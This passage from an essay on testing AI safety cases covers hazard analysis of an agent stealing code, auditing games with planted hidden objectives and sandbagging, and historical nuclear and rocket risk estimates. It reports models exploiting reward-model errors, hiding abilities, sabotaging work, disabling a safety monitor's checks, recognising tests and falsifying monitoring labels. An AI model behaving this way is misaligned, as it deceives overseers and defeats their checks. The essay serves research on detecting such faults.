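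The shutdown command leads to a hazard that depends even less on what the agent can do. The monitors raise an alert, and the blue team decides what it means and shuts the agent down. The four questions identify four ways this can go wrong. The blue team might not shut the agent down during a theft, shut it down when there is no theft, act too late, or keep it offline too long.

Suppose the agent needs six hours to copy the code and the monitors raise an alert after one. A shutdown within ten minutes would stop the theft. But an important experiment needs eight more hours, and the head of research wants to let it finish under closer monitoring. The blue team gives in, and five hours later the agent has all the code.

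The numbers are invented, but the causes come from Mylius: research goals conflict with security, the blue team wrongly believes that extra monitoring is enough, security staff lack the authority to insist, and managers underestimate what a theft would cost. He links a delayed shutdown to 12 of the 18 hazards.

A threat model based on capabilities would cover whether the agent can steal the code and whether it can hide the theft from the monitors. In this scenario it can't hide the theft, but the company loses the code anyway. The same agent could be safe at one company and dangerous at another, depending on who can order a shutdown and what they stand to lose by ordering it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) observes that work on frontier AI safety cases examines capabilities in isolation from any specific deployment. A threat model of that kind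 doesn't include the time between alert and shutdown, or the effect of commercial pressure on that time. Once the hazard is on the list, the remedies are fairly obvious. The company can let security staff stop the agent without asking permission, and can time their response in unannounced drills.

People can also find this hazard without STPA. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which Mylius co-wrote, lists developers' reluctance to shut systems down among doubts from an earlier cybersecurity safety case. The advantage of STPA is that anyone who works through the questions will arrive at the delay, whereas in a brainstorm somebody has to happen to think of it. Analysts still have to draw on their own knowledge of how companies behave to explain the delay.

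Mylius doesn't claim that STPA is the only method that could find these causes, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. His analysis covered deployment but not the work before it. He also notes that the original safety case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, which makes it fairly easy to add to.

The choice of losses is a bigger limitation. All six are losses to the AI company, such as damage to its productivity, reputation or legal position, and none is a harm to the public. Mylius says that a full analysis might consider other people's losses. If it didn't, the later steps would not correct the omission, because they look only for causes of the losses chosen at the start.

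The work STPA requires is probably not a good reason to avoid trying it. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been found earlier. Google made that judgement with hindsight, but preventing even one major incident could easily justify the engineers' time.

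### Writing down the claim that nothing is missing

Reviewers can also challenge the assumption that a list is complete. Steve Barrett and his co-authors apply Bloomfield and Rushby's idea of side-claims to every step that depends on having covered everything.

In one example, a company claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. In that time it has to monitor for incidents, revise the safety case, and carry out the emergency shutdown. The seven-day total is right only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the writers of the safety case have to state that assumption too. A reviewer can then question it, for example by asking who would approve the shutdown on a Saturday.

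A completeness claim, such as "We have identified all relevant cases", shows reviewers where to look for omissions but doesn't identify them. Such a claim is easy to write and hard to refute, so Barrett and colleagues add a checklist of possible defeaters, covering faulty logic, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive biases.

The items on the checklist vary a lot in usefulness. One is whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, and a developer can tick that box without learning anything. The questions about interactions with other systems are better because they can reveal a missing link. The best item is about risks beyond those that immediately come to mind. Its example of a good answer is to include at least one threat that nobody is discussing in the literature, which a team can't do by copying an existing threat model.

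A checklist can still omit hazards. Barrett and colleagues also want challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

### Is each simplification true enough?

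Every safety case contains simplifications. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends searching the argument for them, listing them, and asking whether each is true enough for the decision. It uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that passes this test, meaning a statement that is not literally true but helps people understand. For example, treating a car as a dot on a map works for planning a route but not for parking.

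A small team tried this on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. The team took four simplifications from DeepMind's safety case, including the assumption that human stealth is a fair stand-in for AI stealth. None of them passed; three lacked evidence and became defeaters, and RobotCorp's own controls replaced the fourth.

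Whether a simplification is acceptable can depend on the decision. RobotCorp's limit on financial losses was $10 million, while the reviewers of DeepMind's case used $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss falls between the two, so a simplification that ignores such accidents might be acceptable in an argument about billion-dollar harms, but RobotCorp could not use it.

The trial is weak evidence that the register finds anything new, because the review of DeepMind's case had already criticised its main assumptions. In principle, a register can recover a link that the writers assumed away, if the assumption left some trace in the argument. It is unlikely to recover a variable that nobody considered, because there is no simplification about that variable to list.

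A simpler step in the same trial did better. The team compared RobotCorp's safety case with British government guidance on employees who harm their own organisations, and found that the case had not considered an AI that influences employees, teaches skills to a malicious employee, or gives an outsider access to company systems. RobotCorp's case had left misuse to a separate document, which partly excuses the last omission. Still, the team found several omissions by using a list that other people had written for a different problem, without having to rely on its own imagination.

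The same paper suggests applying HAZOP guide words to a safety case's claims. One claim in RobotCorp's case is that two people review every safety-relevant code change. With "late", an analyst would consider a review that happens after the code is in use, and with "more", a larger number of changes than two people can read. The second possibility introduces the reviewers' workload, a variable that the claim leaves out.

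### Starting from the loss

In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed and works backwards to what could have caused the failure. In an ordinary stress test, the bank assumes a shock, such as a 20 percent fall in house prices, and calculates its losses. British regulators began requiring reverse stress tests after the 2008 crisis.

The shadow banks from the earlier example, with assets of 110 and debts of 100, show why this can help. If their stress tests cover only bad loans, the banks look safe as long as those loans cost them less than 10. An analyst who asks what else could cost them 10 has a reason to consider a hurried sale of assets, which costs 15. That leads the analyst to the possibility of a run.

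This works only if people are free to answer from outside the model. If the bank has a computer search for the worst combination of interest rates, house prices and defaults, the search can only return values for those three variables.

Safety case teams already have a similar exercise, the pre-mortem. Barrett and colleagues word it as "If our safety case failed, what would be the most likely reason why?" Asking for the most likely reason probably encourages familiar answers. A team might learn more by assuming a particular loss and ruling out every cause already on its list. For example, it could suppose that an AI agent has cost its users $2 billion and that investigators have found no stealth, misuse or misalignment, then ask what happened. The reviewers of DeepMind's case did something close to this when they looked for severe harm without stealth and came up with the CrowdStrike outage.

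A fault tree also starts from an accident, but engineers usually fill it in from the system's design, so familiar causes tend to come first. Banning those causes pushes people to look for missing links and variables. Doing so doesn't show how likely the new story is, and a vivid one can easily seem more probable than it is, so the team still has to look for evidence.

The exercise is much weaker at finding missing outcomes, because somebody has to name the loss before the search can start. A team that considers only deaths and financial losses will not discover a gradual loss of human influence. The team could ask customers, junior staff and people who never chose to use the system what they would count as a disaster. It could also run a HAZOP on the system as people actually use it, since working forwards from a deviation sometimes reveals a kind of harm that nobody would have thought to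 name.

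## Can planted failures test whether a safety case would notice one?

Hazard analysis can lengthen the list of dangers, but it can't show whether a safety case would detect a danger that is still missing. A developer can test this by planting a failure, which means deliberately putting a known fault into a system. The developer then gathers the usual evidence on the faulty system and checks whether the argument still supports the conclusion that it is safe. If it does, the conclusion doesn't depend on the evidence, at least for that fault. The false-data tests of macroeconomic models worked the same way.

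### The test step by step

1. The developer writes down which evidence the safety case uses, and which results would make it withdraw the conclusion.
2. A separate team prepares several systems. Some have a planted failure that makes the conclusion false, and the others have none. The team checks that each planted failure really occurs.
3. The people who normally gather the evidence do so in the normal time, without knowing which systems are faulty.
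4. Someone applies the written argument to each set of results and records either "safe" or "not shown to be safe".

The safety case passes if it never classifies a faulty system as safe and classifies most clean systems as safe. Without the second condition, a safety case that rejected every system would pass.

When a faulty system gets through, the developer should look at its test results. If they looked normal, the tests missed the fault. If they looked bad, the argument didn't account for them, a problem that is usually easier to fix.

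What this kind of test reveals depends on which failure the team plants. Suppose a team tests DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro by planting hostile aims in a model that is very good at stealth and situational awareness. The sixteen tests should give high scores, so the case should no longer support the conclusion that the model could not cause severe harm. Suppose the team instead uses a model that is bad at both but openly releases a ruinous software update once in every thousand changes. All sixteen scores would be low, and the case would still support that conclusion. Only the second failure reveals that low scores don't rule out severe harm, and a team that took its ideas from DeepMind's threat model would probably not think of it.

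### What eight out of ten shows

Suppose a safety case detects eight of ten planted failures. It has failed the test, and the two misses are the most useful result because each is a specific gap the developer can study. But the developer will also want to know how likely the safety case is to detect the next failure.

If the next failure is of the same kind as the ten, the best estimate of the chance that the safety case would notice it is around 80 percent. With only ten trials, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 percent. Even catching all ten would be compatible with missing a quarter of such failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that a safety case misses fewer than 1 in 100, a developer would need 299 planted failures without a miss.

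Suppose a new system has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, and the audit finds nothing. If the audit catches 80 percent of faults and never raises a false alarm, the chance of a fault falls to about 2 percent. Given the confidence interval, that chance could be from 0.3 to 6 percent.

All this assumes that real faults resemble planted ones. If only half of them do, and the audit catches 10 percent of the other half, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 6 percent. More than four fifths of the remaining risk then comes from faults unlike the planted ones. Finding 800 out of 1,000 planted failures would narrow the confidence interval for the detection rate to about 77 to 82 percent, but only for faults that resemble the planted ones.

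### A model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team plants something in an AI model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores from its reward model even where the grading was wrong. A reward model is the program that grades a language model's answers during training.

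*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained. The model was first trained on invented research about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rewarding chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught it to exploit 47 of these errors without disclosing why.

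*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different access to the model investigated it, and three found the objective. One successful technique was to examine which of the model's internal features became active as it answered.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. When it failed, it had often fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. That figure may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents.

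The agents relied heavily on searching the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, and agents equipped with it can find the root cause without that data. The researchers also noticed that agents did better with only the early training data, which contained the invented research, than with all of it. The agents seemed to have, in effect, their own threat model, in which misalignment comes from the later stages of training. When they had data from those stages, they mostly searched there instead of in the early data, where the evidence was.

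In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a different tool on a rebuilt version of the model. They trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of the 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them.

That would normally count as a loss in an auditing game. It could still be a success in a test of a safety case, because the safety case only has to avoid concluding "safe", even if it can't explain the fault. Sixteen unexplained habits, some potentially harmful to patients, should be reason enough to avoid that conclusion.

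### Detection rates by tool and behaviour

Testing with one planted objective gives little evidence about others, so researchers have built larger collections. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations, or a subtle preference for one country's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

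| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 percent |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a second AI | 58.0 percent |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 percent |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3 percent |
| The add-on from Shenoy and colleagues | 59 percent |

Shenoy and colleagues measured the last figure themselves and compared it with 53 percent for the next best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for the best tool in their own tests, so the add-on's lead may be only about one percentage point.

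Some tools made the agent perform worse. Steering a model towards honesty often led it to confess to things it had not done, and the agent then wasted effort on false leads. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but misread it. One model became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery even though the Petri summaries described it directly.

Success rates also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. Petri's standard instructions mostly set up opportunities for serious sabotage, and agents that read its summaries often went on to test ideas from them.

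The agent's success depended about as much on how the researchers had planted a behaviour as on the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22 percent on the hardest. A developer who tested a safety case only on the easiest type could badly overestimate how well it works.

These rates are probably out of date, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one may well do better. But they also overstate how useful the results are, because someone would still have to rule out at least nine wrong ideas among the ten guesses.

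Anthropic reported a comparable result in 2025 for an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. The agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours (95 percent interval roughly 35 to 93 percent), and a person still had to review many worrying transcripts. Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named in advance. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Both agents helped with real audits of Claude models, so these figures are relevant to evidence that a safety case might cite.

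### When auditors know that something is there

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so an agent that finds nothing has reason to keep looking. An auditor who has seen fifty clean models in a row may give up much sooner. A collection without clean models also can't be used to measure how often auditors raise false alarms. Suppose an audit catches eight of ten faulty systems but also flags six of ten clean ones. If it flags nothing in a system that had a 10 percent chance of a fault, that chance falls to about 5 percent. It would fall to about 2 percent if the audit never flagged clean systems.

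The remedy is to include clean systems as blind controls. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* uses the simplest version, in which auditors receive two similar models and have to say which one has the hidden behaviour. The auditors still know that one of the two is faulty, which they would not know in a real audit.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder version at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during testing. The other three did not, though some had harmless oddities such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A separate blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

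The blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models and one of the two sandbaggers, and concluded that only the other sandbagger should be deployed. If this had been a safety case, it would have approved only a model that was hiding its abilities.

The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one honest model, but lost confidence in its earlier correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so it finished with two right out of five. Taylor and colleagues think more time would probably have corrected two more verdicts. They also warn that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, without the three honest models, the team's first-round score would have been one out of two instead of one out of five.

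Shenoy and colleagues later applied their add-on to the two sandbagging models. Of these models' answers, 33 percent contained a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 16 percent for AuditBench models that had other faults. This is a useful warning sign, but a reviewer who saw only one model's answers might struggle to tell a 33 percent rate from a 16 percent rate.

### A test of evidence that a real report used

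*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the full procedure. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report had cited the company's audits of new models as evidence that the models were unlikely to sabotage the company. To check the audits, the team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. One of these models was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and got it running again by switching off its checks. The team added two models with no planted sabotage, then ran a lighter version of the normal audit on all five.

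The auditor was a researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits. He worked with an automated agent, had two hours, and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each of the others. Coin tosses would get all five right 1 time in 32, so this is decent evidence that the audit can catch an open saboteur.

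The automated agent did much worse on its own, identifying only one of the three sabotaged models. It produced about 2,100 transcripts and nearly always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. But it left the evidence against the other two models out of its overall report, and their average scores were close to those of the models without planted sabotage. The researcher caught these two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

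The wording of the evidence in a safety case therefore matters. The claim "Average sabotage scores were no higher than for comparable models" would have been true for two of the three saboteurs, while "A researcher read the worst transcripts and found no sabotage" would have been false for all three. If a developer later drops the human reader to save time, the safety case could keep the same structure but lose most of its ability to detect sabotage.

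Treutlein and colleagues point out that the comparison models misbehaved more than publicly released Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. But the saboteurs also did damage in coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. The game didn't include quiet underperformance that looks like honest mistakes, which the team expects to be much harder to find.

### Are planted failures easier to find than natural ones?

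Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on that behaviour alone, while natural faults can develop throughout training. This should make planted behaviours easier to detect.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on small models with harmless quirks, such as steering talk of food towards Italian dishes. The researchers planted each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still succeeded at very different rates. One tool identified the quirk 41 percent of the time in one group of models, but only 16 percent in another that had learned it differently. The method closest to ordinary training usually produced some of the hardest models to read.

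This supports the suspicion that many published detection rates overstate how often methods would detect natural faults. It doesn't provide a correction factor, because the ranking of methods changed from quirk to quirk and between the two types of model the team used.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports audits of 163 models with a planted medical bias about a patient's race, sex or age. Auditors found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. When they used conversation alone, they did best if the model mentioned the bias in its own reasoning. Auditing tools revealed more about models with the racial bias when those models had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about models with the sex bias when those had kept more of their conversational ability. Damage from planting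 can therefore make a test either too easy or too hard.

A natural fault might also disappear during an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation tool on Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 standard evaluations. In ten of them, more than 5 percent of transcripts contained internal signs that the model thought it was being tested, and in seven of those ten it never said so. A planted saboteur that misbehaves whether or not it suspects a test can't show how well an audit would handle one that misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says its own automated audits have a similar limit, because a model may recognise the scenarios as artificial.

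### Planting what the designers did not imagine

People can plant only failures they have thought of. The audits in the Beam report, for example, cover four kinds of behaviour chosen in advance. If a safety team plants examples of those four and the audits find them all, the team still does not know whether the audits would find a fifth kind. Before 2025, hardly anybody would have planted emergent misalignment, since the experts whom Betley and colleagues surveyed found it highly surprising.

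Having a separate team choose the failures helps, as long as that team doesn't see the threat model until it has made its choices. It should know what the system does and who uses it, and it can take ideas from accidents in other industries or from issues that a hazard analysis "parked" as out of scope. The sandbagging game gives some support for this. The practice round used simple models that the red team had made little effort to disguise, and the blue team's methods mostly worked. Those methods broke down once the red team chose models and tests in order to win.

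The separate team should also plant failures outside the AI model. All the games above put the fault in the model, but several omissions in published safety cases concern the people around it. Suppose a safety case relies on two people reviewing every important code change. The team could add 40 harmless but flawed changes to the review queue in a quiet week and another 40 in a busy one. If reviewers catch 36 in the quiet week and 22 in the busy one, the developer has found a link between workload and oversight that no audit of the model would reveal.

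Natural failures are not limited to what testers can imagine. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced this to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists more serious candidates for such a test in case studies from July 2026, in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI.

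A developer could use such a failure as a retrospective test. It would keep each old model and the evidence gathered at the time. After a failure was discovered, it would give that evidence to reviewers who had not heard about the failure, mixed with evidence about models that have no known failure of that kind. It would then ask the reviewers which models the safety case should have approved. Anthropic could do this with what it knew before its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

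It may be hard to find human reviewers who haven't heard about the failure. An AI reviewer whose training data end before the discovery would be a reasonable substitute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose their auditing model partly because it didn't know about the original game. Even so, a retrospective test can use only failures that somebody has found, and undiscovered ones are probably harder to notice.

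## How much probability should be kept for failures nobody has described?

Hazard analysis and planted failures can reveal gaps in a safety case, but they can't show that it is complete. A regulator who reads that a system's risk is 1 in a million therefore has to add some probability for failures the case doesn't describe, because adding none would assume their probability is zero.

### When the argument may be flawed

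A calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this precise by splitting the risk of a catastrophe X into two parts, where A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety case gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is 1 in a million, the argument has a 1 percent chance of being seriously flawed, and a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound adds about 0.000001 to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 0.0001. The total is therefore about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the argued risk. If the developer improves the system until the argued risk is 1 in a billion, and the other two probabilities stay the same, the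 total falls by only about 1 percent.

Keeping some probability for undescribed failures matters most when the stated probability is very small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that black holes made in the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. Suppose the argument for that figure has a 1 in a billion chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in a billion. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10^-18 to the probability of disaster, which is 10^22 times the stated figure.

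P(X | not A) should be roughly the risk that an informed person would have estimated without the argument, because a flaw in the argument removes a reason for confidence but doesn't cause a catastrophe.

The safety report for an earlier collider relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this was poor evidence, because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. They repaired the argument and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

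Doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this for estimates in the middle of the range. But if an argument puts the risk at 1 in a million, the true risk could be much higher but at most 1 in a million lower.

### What could set the chance of a flaw

Retraction rates give a rough lower bound on how often scientific papers are seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate is presumably higher.

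Another approach is to count the steps in the argument. One analysis of the earlier collider concluded in about 30 steps that the risk from an exotic form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

AI safety cases have fewer steps, but each step depends more on judgement. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a cybersecurity safety case with seven components. Assuming that the conclusion needs all seven and that they fail independently, a reviewer would have to be 99.3 percent confident in each component to be 95 percent confident in the conclusion. If she is 95 percent confident in each, she can be only 70 percent confident in the conclusion.

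The kind of flaw matters too. Ord and colleagues separate errors of calculation from errors in the model and errors in the underlying theory. Reviewers can catch a calculation error by repeating the calculation, but this won't reveal structural omissions, which are usually errors of model or theory. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. They understood the physics, so this was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, so the underlying theory was inadequate.

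For AI, a 1 percent chance of a flaw looks too low. Outside reviewers found significant gaps in both DeepMind's safety case and Anthropic's sabotage reports. But METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which suggests that the chance of a flaw is high but the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is fairly low. If those chances were 30 percent and 1 in 1,000, they would add 3 in 10,000 to the estimated risk of catastrophe.

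Those numbers are guesses, and the companies have mostly not offered better ones. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the frameworks that five AI developers published between 2023 and early 2025. None of the five provided for estimating the risk from pathways the developer had not anticipated. The three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster, and they expect honest estimates to look bad. Their request for estimates is reasonable even to someone who expects them to look good, because a developer that thinks the unlisted risk is negligible can say how small it thinks the risk is.

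### What the nuclear analyses missed

Nuclear power has the longest record of formal risk estimates that can be checked against later accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full one, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. Some 60 people worked on it for three years, and they estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They admitted that they could not prove they had considered every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

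Seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had raised doubts about this. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history named after the study's report number. Operators lost control of all eleven relief valves, and for a time the only water reaching the core came from a pump designed for another purpose. The NRC now says the fire drew attention to a possibility its rules had not adequately considered, that one fire can disable several safety systems at once.

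The study's final version added a calculation that gave such a fire a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) harshly criticized this calculation in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* because it treated the failure of the last four relief valves as random, when they had actually failed because their shared air supply ran out. They remark that the same reasoning would give a car that once went 250 miles on a full tank a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

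They also objected to how the study handled doubt about its models. To estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail, it used two models. In one, the rods failed independently, which gave 1 in a trillion. In the other, 1 in 100 single failures spread to all the rods, which gave 1 in a million. The study took the geometric mean, 1 in a billion. But if each model is equally likely to be right, the probability is the ordinary average, about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. The flawed-argument formula also uses an ordinary average, because a small chance that the pessimistic model is right should have more than a negligible effect on the estimate.

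Lewis and colleagues were divided on completeness. They agreed that no fault tree could be mathematically complete, and that what mattered was showing that the omissions were small. Some of them thought that unidentified accidents might at most multiply the estimated risk by a small factor. They reasoned that warning signs of any important missing accident should have begun to appear, and that none had, except possibly Browns Ferry. Others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. The core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted six months after their report.

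### Left out, or listed and judged too unlikely?

How well the study anticipated Three Mile Island depends on how specifically one describes the accident. The study had found that small leaks of cooling water were more dangerous than engineers had thought, and the accident involved a small leak. But it had no sequence in which operators misread their instruments and switched off the pumps they needed. Robert Budnitz, one of the 1978 reviewers, said about forty years after the study that it had captured all the important accident sequences. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) puts the accident outside the analysis because the study's estimate did not include the control room's inadequate instruments.

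Fukushima has the same ambiguity. The study had identified a loss of all electrical power as an important route to a core melt, so Benjamin and colleagues count the 2011 accident as a known risk. But the study did not include the combination of events that caused the loss. Bartel says that it analysed only events that began inside a plant running at full power. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the emergency supply. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* says that the plant's batteries were meant to last up to eight hours while workers restored power, but restoring it took nine days. An analyst who treated the loss of outside power and the loss of the emergency supply as independent would have badly underestimated the danger.

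| Accident | On the list | Missing or underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | Fire | Judged to add almost nothing to the risk |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Small leaks of coolant | Operators misled by their instruments: left out |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Core melt in general | Harmful actions by operators: left out |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Loss of all power | One natural disaster causing all of it for days: left out |
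| Nimrod XV230, 2006 | Fire from leaking fuel | Judged improbable |

(The first four rows compare the accidents with the *Reactor Safety Study*, which did not cover reactors of Chernobyl's design.)

The Nimrod accident is the clearest example of a listed hazard that analysts underrated. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. It listed a fire in the relevant compartment, where fuel could reach hot air ducts, but rated it improbable. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified when it handed over its work. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because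 it had flown for 30 years.

For the Nimrod, somebody only had to look harder at an entry already on the list, so a reserve of probability for undescribed failures would have been the wrong remedy. The NRC uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for what a risk analysis may leave out. The term covers both phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for assessing. Strictly, only the unrecognised phenomena need a reserve, because people can at least argue about a number for the identified factors.

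The historical record also supports using broad categories. "Loss of all power for any reason" would have covered Fukushima, provided that analysts estimated its probability from experience rather than by adding up the causes they could think of.

### By how much did actual risk exceed the estimates?

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure the excess. The world's commercial reactors had three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, which is four times the study's estimate. Excluding Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, as accidents the study didn't cover, lowers the rate to one per 15,000, close to the prediction. On this reading, the study was fairly accurate about the accidents it listed, and most of the excess came from accidents missing from its list.

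Three accidents is a small sample. Even if the estimate of one in 20,000 had been exactly right, there would have been about a 4 percent chance of seeing three or more. The result also changes if we count melted cores instead of accidents. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, which brings the total to five and makes the actual rate nearly seven times the estimate.

The spacecraft comparison draws on more failures. For the Space Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues compared the risk as engineers understood it in hindsight with the risk a thorough analysis could have found at the time. For rockets, they compared failure rates early and late in each programme.

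| System | Total early risk divided by risk from known causes |
|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | About 10 |
| Commercial reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle, before the loss of Challenger | About 5 |
| Atlas rockets | About 3 |
| Delta rockets | About 1 |

Delta did so well because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed on five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The Soviet Union, by contrast, developed Soyuz under extreme time pressure. An AI company that releases a new kind of agent every few months is probably more like the Soyuz programme than the Delta programme.

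To account for unlisted failures, it is safer to add a fixed amount to the argued risk in an AI safety case, as the flawed-argument formula does, than to multiply that risk by ten. The unlisted risk doesn't shrink when a developer reduces the listed one, so the multiplier has to grow, as it did from 4 to 34 in the example with three listed pathways. Multiplying by ten would therefore be too generous to a case that argues for a very small risk. A multiplier taken from rockets that failed once in every few launches is also weak evidence for the right multiplier when the argued risk is 1 in a million.

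Rockets also became more reliable because engineers fixed whatever had caused earlier failures. In each programme, the total chance of failure halved after about 40 flights. Developers can learn from small AI incidents in the same way, but not from a catastrophe that ends their programme.

Analysts can learn some of the same lessons from near misses as from accidents, with less harm. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a 1982 NRC review screened 19,400 reports of events at American reactors from 1969 to 1979. It identified 169 as possible precursors of a serious accident and found 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and Browns Ferry second. Analysts can check whether the risk model has a branch for each event on a list like this. If many events have no branch, the model is probably missing accidents too.

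### Estimating the unseen from overlapping lists

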